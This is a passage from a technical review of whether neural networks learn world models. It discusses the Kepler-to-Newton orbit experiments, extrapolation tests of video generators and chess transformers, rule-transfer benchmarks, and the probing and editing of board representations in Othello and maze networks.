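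Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe this kind of limit in general terms. If two worlds give the same readings in every permitted experiment, no learner can tell them apart, however large it is and however much data it has. In at least one of the two worlds, its squared error will be at least a quarter of the squared distance between their laws, and answering with the midpoint achieves this minimum. But Yuan and Liu want to recover the rule for how the state changes, which for a planet means its acceleration, not the force on it. By that standard, a network that gave the right acceleration everywhere would have recovered the law without determining any planet's mass.

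Their main example raises another possible problem with orbit data. They compare gravity with an attraction that grows in proportion to distance, in units where both equal 1 at radius 1. A body that starts at radius 1 and moves at speed 1 at right angles to the radius follows the same circle under both laws, so even an endless recording without noise would not show which law produced it. Releasing the body from rest at radius 2 distinguishes the laws, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the other law. An experimenter who reads the radius at time 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1 would pick the wrong law about 25% of the time after one release and about 1.5% of the time after ten. With recordings of the circle, the error rate stays at 50% no matter how many are made.

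The simulated solar systems do not have this ambiguity. Many of their orbits are elongated ellipses with the star at one focus, whereas the other attraction would put the star at the centre. The training data are therefore enough to determine the law of acceleration, and only the planets' masses are missing.

### Do the safeguards answer the objection?

In the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues divided the forces in each sequence by the largest one. If the planet's smallest distance from the star is $r_{\min}$, the target becomes

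$$\frac{F}{F_{\max}} = \frac{r_{\min}^2}{r^2},$$

which contains neither mass. The objection therefore doesn't apply to this test. The task is also easier than it sounds, because most planets in our solar system have nearly circular orbits. For Venus, the rescaled force stays within 3% of its maximum, so a learner could do well just by giving the direction of the Sun. The network had only about ten labelled points per planet, but the oracle made good predictions from the same number.

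In the symbolic regression test, Vafa and colleagues left the masses in and compensated by including two labelled points from every test sequence in the fine-tuning data. One point is enough in principle, because the masses don't change along an orbit, so a known force at one distance fixes the force at every other distance. They also kept only the 5,000 test points whose states were most similar to states in the training data.

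But the network can use the labelled points only by memorising something about each of the 1,000 test systems during fine-tuning, whereas the oracle receives both masses as inputs. The comparison therefore shows that the labels are enough for a learner that already has the true state, but not that they are enough for one that has to infer the state from positions.

The missing mass still can't explain the strange formulas. The simulation draws each planet's mass independently of everything else. A network that lacked only the planet's mass would minimise its squared error by using the average planet mass, so its predictions would be proportional to $M/r^2$. Symbolic regression should then return Newton's law without $m$ rather than a formula without $r$.

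Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on 10 million systems of two bodies with comparable masses, each between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses. They recorded positions relative to the centre of mass, so both masses affect the data. The ratio of the bodies' distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the orbital period gives the total. The probe's results were nearly identical to the earlier ones, even with two labelled points from every sequence. Symbolic regression returned $m_1/e^r$, which includes a mass and falls with distance, but far too steeply. Between 1 and 10 AU it falls by a factor of about 8,000, while the force in Newton's law falls by a factor of 100.

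This version answers the objection in principle, but the masses must be hard to infer in practice because such light bodies move slowly. At a typical distance of 21 AU, two bodies of 0.005 solar masses each take nearly 1,000 years to complete an orbit, so a thousand weekly observations would cover only about 2% of it.

The objection is weaker against the probe. The planet's mass is one of the six numbers in the state, but it is never more than 0.001, while distances reach tens of AU. Unless Vafa and colleagues rescaled the state, which they don't mention doing, the planet's mass has almost no influence on a random linear function of the state. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the poor probe result or the poor force vectors in our own solar system, which are much stronger evidence than the five formulas.

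### Ellipses are enough for prediction

The network also did not need to compute forces for its training task. The simulation places each planet by solving Kepler's equation, which gives the planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network that worked out the ellipse, the period and the planet's current position on it could predict every later position as accurately as a network that calculated forces.

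These two networks would have the same information. A planet's position, its velocity and its star's mass are five numbers that determine its orbit. Five other numbers also determine the orbit, except for the direction of travel: the ellipse's length, elongation and orientation, the period, and the planet's place on the ellipse. Apart from that direction, each set can be calculated from the other. Both networks would have the right states in the sense that the two kinds of test use.

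However, a network with the right states could still do badly on the orbit probe. Vafa and colleagues argue that the probe is insensitive to how a network represents the state, because it depends only on whether two states are equal. That is true for Othello and the line, where each state gets a random label. The orbit labels are linear functions of position, velocity and mass, so the choice of coordinates matters. For example, the star's mass in solar masses is the cube of the semi-major axis in AU divided by the square of the period in years. A function that is linear in Newton's quantities can be complicated in Kepler's, and a learner biased toward simple functions of the ellipse would extrapolate differently from the oracle.

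The result therefore supports the conclusion that the network has no strong bias towards functions that are simple in Newton's terms, but not the broader conclusion that it lacks any coherent state. Vafa and colleagues mostly state their claim in the narrower form. This finding matters to anyone who hopes that training on predictions alone will lead a network from Kepler's laws to Newton's, but it is hardly surprising if the training task rewards Keplerian and Newtonian solutions equally.

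### Bins, noise and context length

*From Kepler to Newton* accepts the negative result and looks for its causes in the design of the network and its training. It proposes three changes, the first of which concerns the bins. Each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, is random at the start of training, so the network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together in space.

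To test how well the embeddings encode position, the study fitted a linear function from the embeddings to each coordinate, using the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released. The best fit has an R² of only about 0.86 for both x and y. With bins spread evenly over 100 AU, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. In the predicted coordinates, points on a circular orbit form four blurred clusters, one for each quadrant.

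The study investigated the cause with small transformers trained on sine waves, where it could vary the settings cheaply. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the quality of the learned map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires a little more than twice as much data for an equally good map. Larger embeddings stopped helping beyond about eight dimensions. The formula doesn't extend to the original experiment, where it would predict an almost perfect map with 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens. In the study's own larger runs, with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, improvement slowed markedly as the data grew, while cutting the bins to 128 helped a great deal.

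A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as numbers, but errors then build up. Each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next, so a small error can grow until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Bins at least restrict every prediction to a fixed set of values. The study's second change is to add random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learns to continue from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred bins.

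Neither change produced a Newtonian network, which is why the study also restricted the context, the number of past positions that the network receives. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position $\vec r_{i+1}$ from the last two:

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_i}{|\vec r_i|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A network that receives only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to compute something like the last term.

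To detect what the networks computed, the study used linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to predict a quantity from a network's activations. It fitted them at many places inside each network and reported the highest R². The Newtonian targets were the size of the force and its two components. The Keplerian targets were the two axes of the ellipse and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the star.

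| Positions in the context | Force: R² | Ellipse: R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these context lengths, the readouts became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew. Longer contexts also gave more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Training for accuracy with a long context therefore favours fitting an ellipse.

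The contrast is one of degree, since a linear function of even the long-context network's activations recovers 90% of the variation in the force. The study also doesn't report the same readouts for untrained networks. In its simulations $GM$ is always 1, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. A readout might therefore work well even if the network has learned little. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a learned world model would require checking that an equally simple function of the raw input doesn't work as well.

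### Does this refute the original result?

*From Kepler to Newton* ran a different test on different networks. It says Vafa and colleagues found that the network's internal representations fail to encode gravity, but in the orbit experiment they fine-tuned the network and studied its predictions, not its internal representations. No published study appears to have run the inductive bias probe on a network with numerical coordinates or a short context, so it isn't known whether the three changes would improve the score.

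Only the R² of 0.86 bears directly on the original network. *From Kepler to Newton* calls the poor map a "deal breaker", since a network can't calculate a force without the distance. That seems too strong, because a token identifies its bin exactly and the network's later layers could recover the position non-linearly. The network's accurate predictions suggest that these layers do recover it.

The poor map could still explain why fine-tuning works badly. If the embeddings of neighbouring bins are only loosely related, what the network learns from a labelled point may not generalize to nearby points. With ten labelled points per planet, or a hundred in each dataset of the probe, performance depends almost entirely on this generalization. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

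Shortening the context can't fully fix the original experiment either. Two positions are enough in the study's simulations because the star's mass never changes. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varies by a factor of ten, and a network needs at least three positions to estimate it.

Rounding positions to bins makes this harder still. For a planet 21 AU from a star of average mass, gravity changes the next weekly position by less than a hundredth of a bin, so rounding hides the change. At six-month intervals, the change is about four bins. In the weekly half of the data, a network could detect the pull on most planets only by combining many observations, so the original training set-up often required it to rely on long stretches of orbit.

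The three changes are nevertheless much weaker assumptions than those behind earlier successes. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, which recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture. A preference for smooth space and recent positions doesn't specify any law. But someone still had to choose a context of two positions, and they chose two because Newton's equation needs two.

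### Reading the force without changing the network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, replicated the orbit experiment to find out whether fine-tuning destroys what the network has learned. They trained a transformer of the same size on 10 million orbit sequences and kept its weights fixed while they fitted a linear probe for the force. They then compared the probe with fine-tuning on 50 test sets from outside the training distribution:

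| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function of the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear function of the fixed network's activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The last row reproduces the failure that Vafa and colleagues found. The second row indicates that a linear function could already read information about the force beforehand, and the first row indicates that the network's own processing accounts for much of that readability. So the failure seems to be real, but it doesn't show that orbit prediction taught the network nothing about forces. The network may not use the readable force information for its predictions, though.

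Internò and colleagues also repeated the test on our own solar system. The linear probe's correlation with the true force was above 0.85 for most planets but fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its force estimates for Uranus were off by about 70%. The fine-tuned network did much worse, with a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter, which they interpret as a force pointing away from the Sun.

They attribute the failure to overwriting. Fine-tuning changed the weights of the deeper layers by about 10%. The planet's speed and distance became harder to read from the activations, while the masses stayed as easy to read as before. In their copy of the fine-tuning data, every star had the same mass, so the examples covered only a narrow part of the training range.

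The comparison probably exaggerates the damage from fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues list a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.001, twice the highest rate that Vafa and colleagues tried and five times the one they chose for the force vectors. The linear probe also appears to have had more varied training examples than the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning only the last layer can't harm the layers below it, yet it reached a correlation of just 0.65, so part of the gap between fine-tuning and the probe must have another cause, such as the choice of training data or of the layer to read. Internò and colleagues picked the probe's layer by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which makes the probe's correlation of 0.91 a somewhat optimistic estimate.

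Their claim to have recovered the inverse-square law has weaker support than the correlation. They applied symbolic regression to the linear probe's output, and the best formula was $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term that they treat as noise. A simpler candidate was $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, which makes the force grow with distance. The formula they give for the fine-tuned network matches the first of the five that Vafa and colleagues had published, so it adds no independent evidence. Symbolic regression can produce a formula in which force grows with distance even when the predictions it is fitted to correlate at 0.91 with the true force, so a nonsensical formula is poor evidence that a network has learned nothing about gravity.

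## Does correct prediction in unseen situations show one underlying structure?

The orbit experiment gave a trained network a new task. A tester can also keep the original task and ask for predictions in situations that weren't in the training data. An unseen situation can be a new sequence from the training distribution, a new combination of familiar elements, or values and rules outside the training range.

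### Unseen walks on the line

One hypothetical model of the five-position line is a lookup table of the training walks. A second is a patchwork with a separate list of moves for each of the 100 steps, so its entry for R at step 20 has no connection with its entry for R at step 70. A third applies the same rule at every step, adding one for R and subtracting one for L.

| Test | Lookup table | Separate moves for each step | One rule for all steps |
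|---|---|---|---|
| New random walk of up to 100 tokens | Fails on long walks | Passes | Passes |
| "Stay" after the 50th token, absent from training | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Walk of 150 tokens | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Line with a sixth position | Fails | Fails | Fails at first |

Testing on new random walks rules out only the lookup table, not the patchwork. With about 100,000 training walks, each of the thirteen moves occurs roughly 7,700 times at most steps, enough to fill in the patchwork. To expose it, a tester could generate training walks in which the walker never stays put after the 50th token, then test on walks where it does. The model would have seen both "stay" and late steps in training, but the patchwork would have no entry for the combination. It also has no entries beyond step 100. A transformer could plausibly learn such a patchwork, since there is evidence that transformers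 tend to learn separate solutions for different sequence lengths.

A model can fail these tests and still have a world model. When trained on ordinary walks, the patchwork assigns every walk of up to 100 tokens to the right position, so by the behavioural definition it has a world model of those walks. The single-rule model has a perfect world model of the old line but still makes errors when the line gains a sixth position. To pass that test, a model has to revise its rules based on what it observes.

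Training walks that contain no late "stay" are equally consistent with a line on which a late "stay" sends the walker back to position 1. A model can pass only if its inductive bias favours the simpler rule that "stay" always leaves the walker in place. The test therefore resembles the inductive bias probe, even though it involves no fine-tuning.

### Physical laws in generated video

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested video generators on all three kinds of unseen case. They simulated coloured balls in two dimensions and trained networks with 22 to 310 million parameters from scratch, apart from a pre-trained component that compresses the video. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding or a ball falling in a parabola. Each network received the first three frames, which are enough to determine the velocities,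 and generated the rest.

For the ball at constant speed, the 310-million-parameter network trained on 3 million videos had a velocity error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range of speeds and sizes. This is nearly perfect, since measuring the velocity in the true videos already gives an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427.

To test combinations, Kang and colleagues used scenes with a red ball and four of eight other object types, which makes 70 combinations. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of these and tested them on ten others. Human raters judged 67%, 18% and 10% of the generated videos physically implausible, respectively, compared with 2% to 3% for familiar combinations. The set of six included every pair of object types, so seeing each pair in training wasn't enough for a model to handle new combinations reliably. But the number of training videos also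 rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the improvement could come from more varied combinations, more videos or both.

Kang and colleagues concluded that the networks imitate the most similar training case instead of applying a general law. A network trained only on fast balls made slow balls speed up. When they added mirror images of the training videos, slow balls sometimes reversed direction. A network trained on red balls and blue squares turned every blue ball into a square. As with the late "stay", two rules fit those training videos equally well, "shapes persist" and "blue things are square", and the network learned the wrong one.

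Later results are mixed. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites another evaluation in which larger video generators still failed to extrapolate basic mechanics. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) got better results from six pre-trained generators after training them further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The lamps had five lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and a pendulum's length determines how fast it swings.

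They then tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, and fitted the equation of motion to each generated swing to find the length it matched. For three of the six generators, the fitted length was always outside the training range on the correct side. The most accurate generator, Wan, had a median error of at most 6.3%, whereas the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. A network that imitated the most similar training case would have produced a swing matching the nearest training length.

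### Familiar elements in new combinations

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to choose the move that the chess engine Stockfish prefers. From about 528 million training positions, they removed every one that only pawn promotion can produce, such as a board with three white queens. All of the network's moves were legal in ordinary positions, and about 97% were legal in positions of the removed kinds. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary positions but only about 30% of the removed kinds, so the network generalized the rules much better than the strategy.

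This is weak evidence of a single structure. The network receives the whole board as input, so it has no state to track, and it needs to find only one legal move. A separate rule for each type of piece would be enough. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, only 90% of its moves were legal. Black has only a king on these boards, so little restricts White's moves except the edge of the board and White's own pieces. A network that applied one rule to knights everywhere should have done better.

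Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, designed a stricter test called TailWorld, which combines familiar rules with familiar starting states. In its two-dimensional scenes, a disc hits a movable pillar. The bounciness of the collision and the ratio of the masses vary between scenes, but the objects always look the same. A test runs as follows:

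1. The model receives a demonstration of up to six seconds, which includes a collision under the current rule.
2. It receives half a second of a new scene under the same rule, with different positions and velocities and no collision yet.
3. It predicts the next five seconds.

The rule and the starting state have each appeared in training, but never together. The model can't replay the demonstration, because the new scene starts differently, and it can't infer the rule from the half-second it sees, because that contains no collision. The tester also computes two futures from the same starting state, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule that is common in training. Comparing the prediction with both shows whether a wrong prediction is closer to the future under the common rule.

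The table gives the average position error in metres. The first three methods predict trajectories from positions that another network extracts from the video. The last two are video generators.

| Method | 2D scenes | 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| MaNGO | 0.177 | 0.208 |
| NCF | 0.299 | 0.177 |
| Cosmos | 0.438 | 0.587 |
| Wan | 0.469 | 0.686 |

Xiao and colleagues did not fine-tune the two video generators on these scenes, so the generators' large errors don't show that such networks can't transfer a rule. The other methods' errors are more informative. In one published example, MaNGO's prediction after the collision follows the common rule more closely than the demonstrated rule.

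RIFT is the method that Xiao and colleagues propose. It predicts the next position $p_{t+1}$ as

$$\hat p_{t+1} = p_t + (p_t - p_{t-1}) + A(s_t)\,z + b(s_t).$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and $b(s_t)$ is a correction that depends on the current state $s_t$ but not on the rule. The vector $z$ represents the rule, and $A(s_t)$ determines how the rule affects motion in that state. RIFT solves for $z$ using the demonstration and keeps $z$ fixed in the new scene. When Xiao and colleagues changed only the demonstration, RIFT's predictions shifted in the correct direction in every valid two-dimensional sample.

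That is good evidence that RIFT applies one rule across different states. However, Xiao and colleagues built this property into RIFT by giving each environment a single $z$, so its success doesn't show that a network would learn a shared rule on its own. More accurate positions also didn't always come with more consistent physics. In the two-dimensional scenes, another method, GEPS, had about 2.5 times RIFT's position error but a lower error in total momentum.

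### Coherent under which rules?

*Operator-Mismatch Contrastive Learning for World-Relative Trajectory Coherence* (Octadion, Sundana and Yudistira, 2026) studied models that rank possible futures instead of generating them. Each model observes some motion under a hidden rule, such as a certain strength of gravity, and then scores several candidate futures. The alternatives to the true future are usually corrupted trajectories, such as one in reverse. Octadion and colleagues added a future that is physically valid, but only under a different rule.

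Their baseline picked the true future over the corrupted ones 99.6% of the time, but preferred it to the wrong-rule future only 51% of the time. They call this failure "operator-blindness" and prove that a ranking test can't detect it if the candidates include no wrong-rule future. A future that isn't among the candidates can't affect the ranking. For much the same reason, continuations that are legal from both of two states can't distinguish those states.

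When Octadion and colleagues included futures generated under the wrong rule in training, two types of network preferred the true future 70% and 72% of the time. The figures were 67% and 71% when the rule's parameters were outside the training range, so the improvement doesn't depend on memorised parameters. The same change raised the score from 50% to 74% on CoPhy, an existing dataset of simulated balls with hidden physical properties. But the baseline's ordinary ranking score on CoPhy was also only about 50%, so it combined excellent ranking with insensitivity to the rule only in the team's own simulator.

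It's unclear how far these scores are from the best possible. If two rules differ only in how bouncy collisions are, and nothing collides, both futures fit equally well. In the cases it uses to measure bias, TailWorld avoids this problem by requiring the two futures to differ clearly after a collision. Octadion and colleagues leave testing how well their models distinguish similar rules to future work.

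### Rules that change during the test

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* tests whether learners notice a changed rule. People and language models explore 43 small grid worlds without a goal, then do three tasks in each: fill in a hidden part of a frame, reach a target layout, and detect a change. In the last task, one rule changes partway through, and the learner has to report the first step that breaks the old rules. If the line gained a sixth position, the learner should report the first R from position 5.

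The 517 human participants outperformed five language models from 2025, including o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in every environment and on every type of task. The comparison favours people because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had only one attempt. The study didn't test newer models.

Part of the gap may come from how the models explored. People reset every world at least once, which let them repeat an experiment from the same starting point, but Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. A learner that never runs the right experiment can't infer the rule, even if it is able to represent it. But the models also often kept applying the old rules after observations contradicted them, which poor exploration doesn't explain.

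### Missing structure or missing data?

A model may fail in an unseen situation because it had too little training data or data from the wrong range. Adding more data of the same kind tests whether quantity is the problem. When Kang and colleagues increased their data a hundredfold, the 90-million-parameter network's error outside the training range fell only from 0.433 to 0.358, with a lower value of 0.328 at an intermediate amount of data.

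The range of speeds in the training videos also mattered, even when the number of videos stayed the same. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues kept the number at 200,000 but trained the network only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. Balls with speeds in between drifted towards one group or the other. When the gap was narrower, the network got most of them right. A single failure in the gap therefore shows that the network hadn't learned from those videos that a ball keeps its speed, but not what it could learn from better coverage.

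TailWorld controls for how often each rule occurs. Rare cases keep 5% of the training samples while the common rule becomes up to 16 times as frequent as the rare one, so any increase in error must come from the imbalance and not from fewer rare examples. Some preference for common rules is sensible when the evidence is weak. RIFT makes this explicit by choosing a rare rule over a common one only if

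$$E_{\text{common}} - E_{\text{rare}} > \tau \log \frac{n_{\text{common}}}{n_{\text{rare}}},$$

where $E$ measures how badly a rule explains the demonstration, $n$ counts its training examples and $\tau$ sets the strength of the preference. For a rule that is 16 times as common, the right-hand side is about $2.8\tau$. A tester should therefore also vary the length of the demonstration. An error that disappears with a longer demonstration was due to weak evidence.

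A model can also have the right rule but start from the wrong state. Li and colleagues released their simulated lamp from rest at 60 degrees. One generator, Hunyuan, left the lamp hanging motionless at that angle when given a single frame. It made the lamp swing when given two seconds of a true swing that ended in the same pose, and wider swings took longer, as with a real pendulum. This effect is small. The period is only 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10, and the effect accounts for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos.

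Five of the six generators reproduced the effect when given two seconds of motion, but only Wan did so from a single frame, in three of four runs. To check whether the generators had just copied the period from the two seconds, Li and colleagues substituted an artificial swing whose period didn't depend on its width, and most of the effect remained.

The same explanation, difficulty in reading the state from the frames, seems less likely for the earlier failures with moving balls. On their project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues describe a version of the collision experiment in which the network also received the starting state as numbers. Its errors outside the training range were slightly higher than with video alone.

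### The interpolation objection

Success in unseen situations can also be misleading, because a model trained on broad data may just interpolate between similar cases. In another collision experiment, Kang and colleagues left square regions out of the training range of starting velocities for two balls. The network predicted collisions inside these gaps almost as accurately as familiar ones, but made large errors beyond the outer edge of the training range.

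They describe the collision as a non-linear function, but for balls of fixed mass that meet head-on, the velocities afterwards are linear in the velocities before:

$$v_1' = \frac{(m_1 - m_2)\,v_1 + 2m_2\,v_2}{m_1 + m_2}.$$

Any pair of velocities inside a hole is a weighted average of pairs around it, and the outcome is the same weighted average of their outcomes. A network could therefore fill the hole by averaging, without learning the formula for collisions. The failures beyond the edge are more informative, because the same formula holds there and a network that had learned to compute it would have succeeded.

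One control is therefore to test cases that no average of training cases can match, as Li and colleagues did with lamp lengths. Another is to change one thing and check whether the prediction changes correctly. In 63 variants, Li and colleagues halved, stopped or replaced the shaking after six seconds. A generator passed a variant if the error in its predicted change was less than half the size of the true change. Wan passed 60, and the weakest generator, SANA, passed 27. Because the motion before the edit was the same in each case, a generator couldn't pass by continuing the original video.

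Neither control is complete if the tester doesn't know what the model trained on. The lamp lengths were new only relative to the 5,206 earthquake videos. The generators' original training data may well have included swinging objects of many lengths, in which case the test was still partly interpolation.

Li and colleagues partly addressed this by training two networks on the same videos without a pre-trained generator. These networks had about half of Wan's error on ordinary validation cases and reproduced the longer period of wide swings after two seconds of motion. But their fitted lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan's did in all 36. When a scene contained three hanging objects, the two networks merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video.

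The networks that were more accurate on familiar cases extrapolated worse, and pre-training accounted for much of the difference. The two comparison networks were also much smaller than Wan. The comparison doesn't show whether pre-training gave Wan a more general rule or just more cases to interpolate between. Separating these explanations would require control over the whole training set, which Kang and colleagues had for everything except the video compressor.

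## Can a model carry a world model that tests of behaviour miss?

A network could track an Othello board correctly in its middle layers and still pick an illegal move because a later layer misuses the information. The tests so far use only a model's outputs, so they can't distinguish this network from one that never tracked the board. Researchers tell the two apart by reading the board state from the network's activations, then changing those activations to see whether the predictions change to match.

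### Reading the board

The Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 have eight layers, each of which produces a vector of 512 numbers after every move. A probe is a separate classifier that predicts the contents of a square from one of these vectors. They trained their probes as follows:

1. Run the network on many games and save one layer's vector after each move.
2. Label each vector with the true contents of the square: black, white or empty.
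3. Fit the classifier on 80% of the labelled vectors, without changing the network's weights.
4. Measure its errors on the other 20%.

A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and picks the class with the highest score. Li and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a small two-layer neural network. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the eight layers. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

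| Othello network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe reads the board well, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, raises the concern that the network might store only the moves, leaving the probe to compute the board from them. The untrained network provides some evidence against this, because it also carries information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe gets a quarter of its squares wrong. Training might still make the moves easier for a probe to use, so a successful linear probe would be more convincing evidence that the network stores the board.

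### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a game, chose one square and flipped its disc, which turns the true board into an altered board $B'$. They then adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe $p$ reported the altered board:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial\, \ell(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Networks are usually trained this way, except that here the weights stay fixed and the activations change. Li and colleagues edited five successive layers, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

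If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, the network's $N$ most likely moves should be exactly those. The error score is the number of legal moves missing from the network's list plus the number of illegal moves on it. Over 1,000 edits, the average score was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without editing. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one and adds two to the score, so at least 94% of the edits produced no errors.

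Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. The average error was even lower, at 0.06, compared with 2.59 without editing. No memorised game could have supplied the right moves for these boards, so the low error is strong evidence that the network computes its predictions from something like a board.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe can read the board accurately if each disc is labelled as the current player's or the opponent's. On the network trained on random games, a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached an accuracy of 99.6%, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75%. The earlier linear probes were weak because they labelled discs by colour, though their results had suggested that the network encoded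 the board in a complicated way.

The difference arises because the players alternate. Let $u$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $p$ be 1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. The disc is black if $u \times p = 1$ and white if $u \times p = -1$. This product isn't a linear function of $u$ and $p$, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from them. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, which is close to the 75% Nanda and colleagues observed.

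Their result also largely addresses the worry about powerful probes. A linear function of the moves cannot determine which discs have flipped, so the network must have done most of that computation.

The edits became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the activations to turn an opponent's disc there into one of the current player's. The average error was 0.10, slightly below the earlier method's 0.12 on the same task. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave an error of 0.02, compared with 2.73 without editing.

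A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model. Nanda and colleagues describe a network that computes gravity and stores the square of a distance. A linear probe for the distance would do poorly, even though the network has the quantity it needs for the calculation. The same caution applies to the poor linear readout of position from the orbit network's embeddings.

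### Mazes

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found a network whose internal state works in situations where its ordinary behaviour fails. They trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each text lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, and then gives the start, the target and the shortest path. They studied two networks, Stan and Terry, which have about 19 million parameters each and solve 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes respectively.

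In both networks, parts of the first layer copy the two cells of a connection into the activations at the semicolon that follows. To find out how the networks encode connections, Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labels to rebuild each activation vector from a few features out of a large set. Terry has one feature for each connection. Stan uses two, one specific to the connection and one that appears at semicolons in general.

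Spies and colleagues then switched connections on and off by changing these features. Adding a connection changed the path correctly more often than removing one. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases. But Stan failed when the text itself listed more connections than the training mazes had, because its way of encoding token positions doesn't extend to longer inputs. A tester who judged Stan only by its answers to longer texts would conclude that it can't handle an extra connection, even though its later layers sometimes can when the connection is added by changing features.

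However, the maze is a weaker example of a learned world model than the Othello board. A connection appears in the text as two cells next to each other, so a simple function of the tokens could detect it. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, such a world model doesn't count as learned, although the edits show that the network uses it.

### A board made of local rules

The Othello probes show that the network represents the board, but not how it computes that representation. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from the MATS research training programme, looked for the method and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

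One rule concerns four squares in a row, A4 to D4. If a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 hold discs, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is often right, but the rule also fires when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

The team found similar rules for legal moves. A move is legal if a straight line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's discs. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board. The team found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns almost without error, and the neurons in three of the later layers cover 75.2% of all patterns. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game.

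Individual neurons usually have little effect, though. Switching off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the associated move by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, switching them off raised it by 15%, so those neurons seem to lower the probability of legal moves. All legal moves were equally likely in the training data, and the team suspects that the last layer evens out the probabilities.

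Vafa and colleagues cite this work, together with a 2024 study of arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues, as evidence of "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. But a set of separate rules can give exact answers. To add 47 and 36, for instance, a network could combine a rule that the last digit is 3 with another that the answer lies between 80 and 89, which leaves only 83.

In Othello, the local rules are also compatible with the probe results, because they describe how the network computes the board and then uses it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) assumes both local rules and a board representation. It searches for neurons that follow rules, and describes the network as updating its board and then predicting legal moves from it. It also cites earlier work in which single-layer transformers developed a linear board representation.

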